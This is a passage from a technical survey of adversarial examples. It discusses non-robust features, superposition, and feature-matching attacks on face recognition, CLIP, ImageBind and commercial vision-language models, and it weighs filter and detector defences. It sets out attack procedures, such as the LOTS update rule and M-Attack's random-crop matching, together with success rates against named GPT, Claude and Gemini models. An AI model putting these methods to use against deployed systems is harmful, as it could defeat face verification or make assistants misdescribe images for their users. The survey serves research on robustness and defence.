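The pictures matched to the ordinary network mostly still looked like their starting pictures, so they were in effect feature adversaries labelled with the guide's class. A new network trained on them classified ordinary photographs with 87.68% accuracy, well above the 63.3% from label adversaries with random targets. However, the matching had no perturbation budget and ran for 1,000 steps, so the comparison doesn't show that copied representations carry more information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats both matching experiments and finds the same pattern.

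Training a new network on the pictures matched to the adversarially trained network gave it some of that network's robustness, though much less than adversarial training does. Part of the lost robustness came from testing the new network on a different kind of picture from those it was trained on. At ε = 0.25, one such network was 77.33% accurate on its training pictures, 62.49% on new pictures made the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test pictures.

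Ilyas and colleagues tested these networks with up to 2,500 steps of PGD. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. For an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 18.93%, close to the original figure. For an L∞ budget of 4/255, they report 12.37% in one test and 3.52% in another, and found that the choice of data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) could make a large difference. This L∞ budget is harsher because it allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.87. The gain in robustness is therefore real but small under the budget for which the researchers designed the pictures, and it carries over poorly to a different one.

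### What adversarially trained networks represent

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) examined the matched pictures themselves. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet, both normally and adversarially, and again matched the last hidden layer without limiting how much the pictures could change.

For the ordinary network, the altered picture usually looked nearly identical to its starting picture, as in Sabour and colleagues' experiments. For the adversarially trained network, it came to look roughly like the guide, with the main objects and shapes recognisable, whichever picture the search started from. The same happened when the search started from random noise, and when the guide came from a class absent from the network's training data.

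The researchers then limited the L2 norm of the change. A small change was enough for a close match on the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained one needed a limit far larger than the budget used in training. Features of the guide began to show in the picture even when the limit was small and the match was poor.

Adversarial training makes feature-matching attacks much harder to hide, because an attacker can only match the guide image's features closely by letting the guide become visible.

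Part of this follows from the network's resistance to label attacks. If no perturbation within the budget can change a picture's label, none can bring its representation within the safe radius of a guide from another class, since every representation inside that radius gets the guide's label. But this argument does not apply to larger budgets, where Engstrom and colleagues still found that a close match required a large change. It also does not apply to pictures whose labels an attacker can still change. At ε = 0.5, these are more than a fifth of the pictures that the CIFAR-10 network above classifies correctly without an attack.

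The evidence is sample pictures and a graph of average distances. It depends on what gradient descent could find, so it doesn't prove that no hidden match exists.

In their replies to comments on the 2019 paper, the researchers compare individual layers by dividing the largest change that a small perturbation can cause at a layer by the average distance between its representations of two different pictures. By this measure, the first few layers of ordinary VGG and AlexNet networks were almost as stable as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the later layers of the ordinary networks were not. Every layer of the adversarially trained network was stable.

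### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper suggests that all adversarial examples exploit useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that apparently don't. He attacked a network f while also protecting the correct label y on ten other networks trained for the same task:

minimise loss_f(x + δ, t) + average over i of loss_i(x + δ, y)

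The first term pushes f towards the target t. The second penalises any change that would mislead the other ten networks, so the attack should avoid features that networks share. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the attack produced the chosen label on f and on a newly trained network.

| Attack | On f | On a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
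| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% |

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. With his L∞ attack, the new network scored 2.5% on ordinary pictures against the correct labels and 75.9% against the shifted labels, so it had learned only what the pictures visibly showed. With PGD, the standard attack, the scores were 23.7% and 40.4%. Even this was a weaker result than in Ilyas and colleagues' test, where the network scored higher against the correct labels.

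The experiment shows that an attacker can fool one network with perturbations that teach nothing useful to a new network trained on the relabelled images. The perturbations may still contain useful features of the original class, because the second term also rewards changes that increase the ten networks' confidence in the correct label.

Nakkiran also gave an example with no fragile features in the data. Each picture is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such pictures, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test picture. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. It became fragile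 by fitting the wrong labels, much as Tanay and Griffin's SVM did by fitting noise pictures.

In reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist and say they never meant to exclude them. They claim that useful non-robust features also exist, so repairing the bugs would not remove every adversarial example. They add that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, because the attack whose examples teach a model nothing also fails to transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also distinguishes adversarial examples that use features of the data from those that don't, and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

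A second criticism, from Nakkiran, is that the definition is vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all natural pictures. The counterpart can be the robust feature plus a term that is zero on natural pictures but that a small perturbation can make large. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows features of roughly this kind, and rely on the experiment to exclude them. An attack on such a feature would change only the added term, so a network trained on the fixed-target set would link the robust part to the wrong label and fail on ordinary pictures. The real networks reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures.

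Nakkiran also points out that if someone perturbs each training picture towards the next class but keeps its correct label, a network trained on the result should learn to answer with the previous class. He estimates from the 43.7% figure that someone who could make small changes to the CIFAR-10 training pictures could make the network call cats "bird" and dogs "deer" that often.

### Features under other kinds of training

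Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They trained networks on sets of matched pictures using three such methods: contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give two altered copies of the same picture similar representations; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion modelling, in which it learns to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting representations.

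The table gives accuracy as a share of what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. The "robust" pictures came from an adversarially trained network and the "non-robust" ones from an ordinary network.

| Dataset and training method | Robust pictures | Non-robust pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 79.1% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, lowest of all methods | 79.1% | 30.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, with labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
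| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |

They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They compared these features to a backdoor, which is a meaningless pattern that a network has learned to associate with a label.

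Ilyas and colleagues partly anticipated this in their 2019 replies. They wrote that they did not claim every model would learn the useful non-robust features in its data, and that only certain architectures might be able to learn some of them. Their definition also measures usefulness by agreement with the label, so a feature can count as useful even if a network trained without labels never learns it.

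The matched pictures put those networks at a particular disadvantage. A non-robust picture might show a ship with a faint pattern taken from a dog. A network that has to fill in missing patches, or recognise another copy of the picture, can do so from the ship, and nothing in its training leads it to learn the pattern. The low scores show that these methods tend to miss such patterns, but they don't undermine the relabelling experiment, which remains good evidence that the patterns predict labels.

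### Three features in two dimensions

Two recent papers look for an explanation in how a network stores its features. A feature is a property, such as "furry", that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap. This is called superposition.

With two activations, a network can represent three features as arrows of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two arrows is −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃, and reading off the first feature gives

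v₁ · h = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features.

| Strengths | Values read off | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.2, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, ReLU removes the interference and the network recovers the strengths exactly. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. In the last row, an attacker has changed each strength in the first row by 0.4, which lowers the first feature from 1 to 0.2. With three perpendicular directions, the same change would have lowered it only to 0.6.

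A real layer may contain far more overlapping features. If 100 of them each have a dot product of 0.05 with a target feature, raising one by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the target, and raising all of them adds 0.5. The attacker slightly changes many unrelated features, which could explain why perturbations look like noise.

### Evidence for superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 activations and then rebuild them. These networks store more features in superposition when features occur less often, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition by changing how often features occurred. They attacked each network with a perturbation 10% as long as a typical input, chosen to make the rebuilt features as wrong as possible.

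Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the amount alone doesn't determine vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of features matters too.

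The experiments on real classifiers used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with four levels of adversarial training, from none to an L2 budget of 5. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so the experiments used sparse autoencoders as a substitute. These try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large learned set. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its activations. Less superposition would produce this result, but so would activations that were simpler for other reasons.

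Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work with classifiers whose interference they can calculate. They first posted the paper in October 2025. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network with encoder weights W must squeeze this evidence through a narrow hidden layer. If w_j and w_t are the directions that the network uses to score the current class and the target, the best L2 perturbation is proportional to

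Wᵀ(w_t − w_j)

When the class directions overlap, the best attack changes the evidence for other classes as well as for classes t and j, in proportion to how much each class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_j. If the directions were perpendicular, the attack would change only the evidence for t and j.

The researchers compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. This match does not by itself show that the network uses superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the gap between two scores in a linear network, and PGD should follow that gradient either way. The stronger evidence is that the perturbation changes the network's answer while the correct answer, recomputed from the altered evidence, stays the same.

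Their more distinctive finding is that transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements of features in their hidden layers became more alike. Correlations in the data influence which features end up near each other in these arrangements. Only the overlaps between features need to match, so one network's hidden layer can be a rotation of the other's. As in Gupta and colleagues' proof, such a rotation doesn't stop a change to the picture from transferring.

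They trained vision transformers on real pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. This layer had between 20 and 100 dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They report that successful attacks had the structure predicted by the overlaps between class directions. They also studied a version without the narrow layer, where weight decay alone led the network to use fewer dimensions than it had.

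### What would separate the explanations

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient to cause them, and present this as an addition to the features view. Superposition can't be necessary, since Tanay and Griffin fooled linear classifiers with only two classes.

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Both predict that adversarial training should lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, one because the network gives up useful features and the other because it can store fewer of them. The autoencoder result also fits both, because a network that has dropped its non-robust features would have fewer features to rebuild.

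The relabelling experiment favours the features view. To explain it, Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks trigger interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right. But a frog picture doesn't normally contain the unrelated features that happen to interfere with "frog" in one network, so a second network that learned only those features would have little to help it recognise an ordinary frog. The perturbation must also contain something that real frog pictures share, as the features view predicts.

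Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task supports superposition as at least one cause of adversarial examples. Every input value in the task is real evidence for its class, and a classifier that added up the evidence would label the altered inputs correctly, so the mistakes come from the compression.

A direct test would keep the training pictures the same and change only how much the network's features overlap. A network with room to store every feature separately should become much harder to fool if interference is the main cause, but remain easy to fool if the main cause is non-robust features in the data. The narrow layer in the vision transformers allows this test only for the directions used to score the classes, and Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to control superposition throughout a real network.

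## Systems whose output is a representation

A face recognition system has to handle people its network never saw in training, so it cannot choose from a fixed list of labels. Instead, it compares the features of a new photograph with stored features. An attacker therefore has to control the representation itself, and feature matching is the direct way to do that.

### Matching a stored face

Engineers usually remove the network's last layer and use the activations just before it as a description of the face. For each known person, the system stores a template, the average of these activations over several photographs. It accepts a new photograph as that person if the distance between the photograph's activations and the template is below a threshold.

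Rozsa, Günther and Boult attack such systems in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (LOTS stands for layerwise origin-target synthesis). With t for the template and φ(x) for the features of the attacker's photograph, each step computes

G = ∇ₓ ½‖t − φ(x)‖²

and then updates the picture:

x ← x − G / max|G|

Because the gradient is divided by its largest entry, each step changes one pixel value by a full grey level and the others by less. Suppose three pixel values are 120, 80 and 60, and their gradient entries are 4, −1 and 1, where 4 is the largest entry for the whole picture. The first step gives 119, 80.25 and 59.75. LOTS rounds a copy to whole grey levels for testing but continues from the unrounded values. If the gradient stays the same, the values after three steps are 117, 80.75 and 59.25, which round to 117, 81 and 59. If LOTS continued from the rounded copy instead, the last two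 values would stay at 80 and 60, because rounding would undo each change of 0.25.

The attack stops when the rounded picture is close enough to the template. Rozsa and colleagues set the threshold at a Euclidean distance of 630.46 or a cosine distance of 0.1544, so that the system would wrongly accept one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. They did not limit the size of the perturbation, but counted an attempt as a failure if it had not succeeded after 500 steps.

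The experiments used photographs of twelve people and targeted, for each, every other person among the 2,622 that the VGG Face network could name. The attack reached every target on both distance-based systems. When the same network was used as an ordinary classifier, attacking the label succeeded about 98.4% of the time and matching the template about 98.3%. The changes to the photographs were also slightly less visible on the distance-based systems.

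The researchers conclude that systems using deep features are easier to attack than classifiers, but the comparison depends on the threshold. For a classifier to output the target's label, the target must score higher than 2,621 other people. A photograph passes the distance-based test if it is near enough to one template, even if another template is nearer. A stricter threshold would make the attack harder, and the researchers leave open whether the changes would then become visible.

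### One photograph or an average

A photograph's features depend on the person, pose, lighting and expression. Averaging features across photographs cancels much of the variation from the last three, so the template may differ from the features of every real photograph.

Suppose two photographs of the target have features (4, 3) and (4, −3), so their average, the template, is (4, 0). An attacker who matches the first photograph exactly is 3 away from the template and 6 away from the second photograph, while one who matches the template is 3 away from each photograph. More generally, if photographs scatter independently around a person's average with a mean squared distance of s², the mean squared distance between two photographs is 2s². The average is therefore the better target if the attacker doesn't know which photograph the system will use for comparison.

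Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, tested altered faces against both templates and single photographs. They used Sabour and colleagues' method with a guide photograph, and stopped when the guide person's template was the nearest of 500. With changes limited to 5 to 10 grey levels, this succeeded for 95.6% to 96.3% of faces. They then compared the altered faces with another photograph of the guide person, counting a cosine similarity above 0.448 as a match. Between 92.8% and 93.9% matched, compared with about 4% before the attack.

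Only 34.9% of face pairs passed after the Carlini-Wagner label attack. But 50.5% of the same pairs had passed before the attack, although they supposedly showed different people, so the two tests did not start from comparable pairs. The comparison is clearer for the versions that accepted any wrong identity, where feature matching raised the pass rate from about 20% to 81% and the label attack raised it only from 8.0% to 9.3%. Massoli and colleagues also found that label attacks usually left the features farther from the wrong person's average.

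Feature matching also left many faces recognizable as the original person. With changes limited to 10 grey levels, only 26.2% of targeted altered faces failed to match another photograph of that person. Many probably matched both people, because the attack stopped once the target's template was nearest, leaving the features between those of the two people.

### When the guide is a text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has one encoder for images and another for text. Training on captioned pictures gives a picture and its caption similar representations and pushes apart the representations of unrelated pictures and captions. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog". The label is the class whose text representation has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's representation. This is called zero-shot classification because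 it needs no further training on those classes.

If every representation is scaled to length 1, cosine similarity is simply a dot product. The text representations then do the work of the weights in a classifier's last layer. Writing ψ(t) for the representation of the target's text, an attacker can solve

maximise cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t))

This is a feature-matching attack that uses a text as its guide. It is also a label attack because it raises the target class's score, much as the logit loss does.

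An example with two-dimensional representations shows that the two aims still differ. Let the texts for "dog", "cat" and "aeroplane" have the representations (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and let the guide, a photograph of an aeroplane, have the representation (−0.6, 0.8). The table gives the cosine similarities for a photograph of a dog and three altered versions of it.

| Picture | Representation | "Dog" | "Cat" | "Aeroplane" | Guide photograph |
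|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.28 | −0.80 |
| Altered until the label changes | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Matched to the text | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Matched to the guide photograph | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |

All three altered pictures get the label "aeroplane". The one that matches the guide photograph is the least similar to the aeroplane text, but it has the largest gap between its similarity to that text and its similarity to the other texts.

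The label also depends on which other texts are in the list. A picture at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to "cat" and 0.80 to "aeroplane", so its label is "cat". Removing "cat" from the list changes the label to "aeroplane", but the picture's similarity to the guide photograph stays at 0.28.

### Adversarial illusions

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) used this objective against ImageBind, the encoder that Salman and colleagues later attacked with guide pictures. The experiment gave each of 100 ImageNet pictures a random target text and ran 7,500 steps of PGD. The table shows the average similarity to the target text and how often that text became the label.

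| Largest change to a pixel value | Similarity to target text | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0.574 | 93% |
| 4/255 | 0.868 | 100% |
| 16/255 | 0.955 | 100% |

Unaltered pictures had an average similarity of 0.288 to their correct texts. A change of one grey level made pictures more similar than that to a false description.

These figures also separate matching a text from matching a photograph. If one picture has similarity a to a text and another has similarity b, their similarity to each other is at most

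ab + √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

With a = 0.955 and b = 0.288, the limit is 0.56, so an altered picture this close to the text cannot closely match a typical photograph of the target class.

Changing the label also takes less searching than changing what another program produces from the representation. In a further test, the attacker could send pictures to ImageBind and see their representations, but not its gradients. When the search stopped at the first success, the average similarity was 0.26 and 98% of pictures had the target label. A generator that draws new pictures from ImageBind's representations produced none that a separate classifier recognised as the target. Continuing to 100,000 queries raised the similarity to 0.37, and the classifier then recognised the target in 38% of the generated pictures. The generator was unreliable, scoring only 42% on unaltered pictures in a related test.

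Examples computed on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, gave the target label on ImageBind every time. The two models are closely related, because ImageBind's image encoder started from CLIP's weights. Only 3% of the examples transferred directly to Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon. Starting from these examples and querying Titan about 18,000 times per picture raised the rate to 42%, at a cost of roughly one dollar per picture.

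### Making commercial models misdescribe pictures

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which can then describe the picture. Attackers usually cannot see a commercial model's encoder, so they often alter an image to match a guide image's representation in open encoders and hope that the result transfers to the commercial model.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, call their version M-Attack. It has three CLIP encoders as surrogates, a limit of 16 grey levels and 300 steps. At each step, the attacker:

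1. Cuts a random region covering at least half of the altered picture, and enlarges it to full size.
2. Cuts a random region from the guide image in the same way.
3. Computes the cosine similarity between the two regions on each surrogate.
4. Changes the altered picture to raise the average similarity.

Because the region keeps moving, many parts of the picture have to contain details of the guide. Comparing whole pictures produced the closest match on the surrogates but the worst transfer, so a close match on a known encoder is a poor predictor of success on an unknown one.

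To judge the results, the researchers asked each commercial model to describe both the altered picture and the guide. A language model scored how similar the two descriptions were, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The researchers also wrote several keywords for each guide and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered picture. The table gives results for 100 pictures.

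| Model | Similar description | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

The 95% success rate therefore means that the description resembled the guide's but usually lacked some of its main details. Smaller changes also succeeded much less often, with rates of 26%, 11% and 1% at a limit of 4 grey levels.

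Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that M-Attack's successive gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions. The similarity between the gradients of two image regions fell below 0.1 once the regions overlapped by less than 80%. A vision transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, so a small shift changes which pixels fall into each one.

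Their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from several regions at each step. If a single region's gradient has variance σ² and the average correlation between the errors of different regions is ρ, the variance of an average over K regions is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²

With ρ = 0.1, ten regions reduce this limit to 19% of σ², and a hundred reduce it only to about 11%. This fits the researchers' finding that ten regions gave most of the benefit. They also add pictures similar to the guide as extra targets, because cropping the guide at random can remove the content the attacker wants to copy.

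The reported success rate on some of the newest models was higher with M-Attack-V2 than with M-Attack. It rose from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was therefore easier to mislead than either GPT model, whereas in the 2025 tests the GPT models were the easiest to mislead and the Claude models the hardest.

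In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (October 2026) reported a larger test, with 1,000 pairs of pictures and a stricter pass mark of 0.5. Their attack, IAU-FOA, matches the representations of both the whole picture and its parts. It groups each picture's patch features into ten clusters, then pairs similar clusters, giving less weight to those with no good counterpart. It also varies brightness and colour balance during the attack, and uses five surrogates. The table shows results from August 2026 with a limit of 16/255.

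| Model | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

The choice of pictures affects these rates considerably. On six slightly older commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% over 1,000 pairs but 85.5% over 100. M-Attack-V2 also scored about ten points higher on the smaller set, so those pairs were probably easier. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, especially when the pass marks differ.

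### Filters, detectors and robust encoders

Compressing a picture as a JPEG before encoding it can remove much of the perturbation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this reduced how often attacks on ImageBind produced the target label from 100% to 5%. When they included an approximation of JPEG compression in the attack, the rate rose to 88%.

Jia and colleagues tried six filters on the set of 100 pairs, without adapting their attack to any of them. JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective filter, a learned one called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%.

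A stronger kind of filter rebuilds the picture with a generative model. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) generate several versions this way and combine the system's answers for them. They report that this reduces the success of adversarial illusions on ImageBind to almost zero. The JPEG result suggests testing such a defence against an attacker who includes the generative model in the attack.

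Massoli and colleagues instead tried to detect altered faces by measuring how far a face's features lay from each person's average at 16 points in the network. They trained the detector only on label attacks, but it also separated targeted feature-matching attacks from ordinary faces, scoring up to 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). For feature attacks in which a match to any wrong person counted as success, the best score was 0.70. They did not test attacks designed to evade the detector.

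Robust training would change the encoder so that no perturbation within the budget could move a picture's representation by more than some distance γ. In the two-dimensional example, the original picture's similarity to "dog" is 0.36 higher than its similarity to "cat", and the two texts are 0.63 apart. The label therefore cannot change to "cat" if γ is below 0.36/0.63, or 0.57, and "aeroplane" is farther away.

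Zhang and colleagues expect such training to reduce a multimodal encoder's accuracy too much, because some tasks depend on differences smaller than γ. They cite earlier work in which adversarial training without labels reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they did not test their prediction by training a robust multimodal encoder.

They also argue that no single L∞ budget suits every picture, because a change above 0.3 can leave the content recognisable while a smaller one replaces it. That is a problem for a complete definition of robustness, but it doesn't rule out protection against the small changes in these attacks, since 0.3 is almost five times the usual 16/255. Engstrom and colleagues' results with adversarially trained classifiers are more encouraging, because a close match required changes large enough to make the guide visible.
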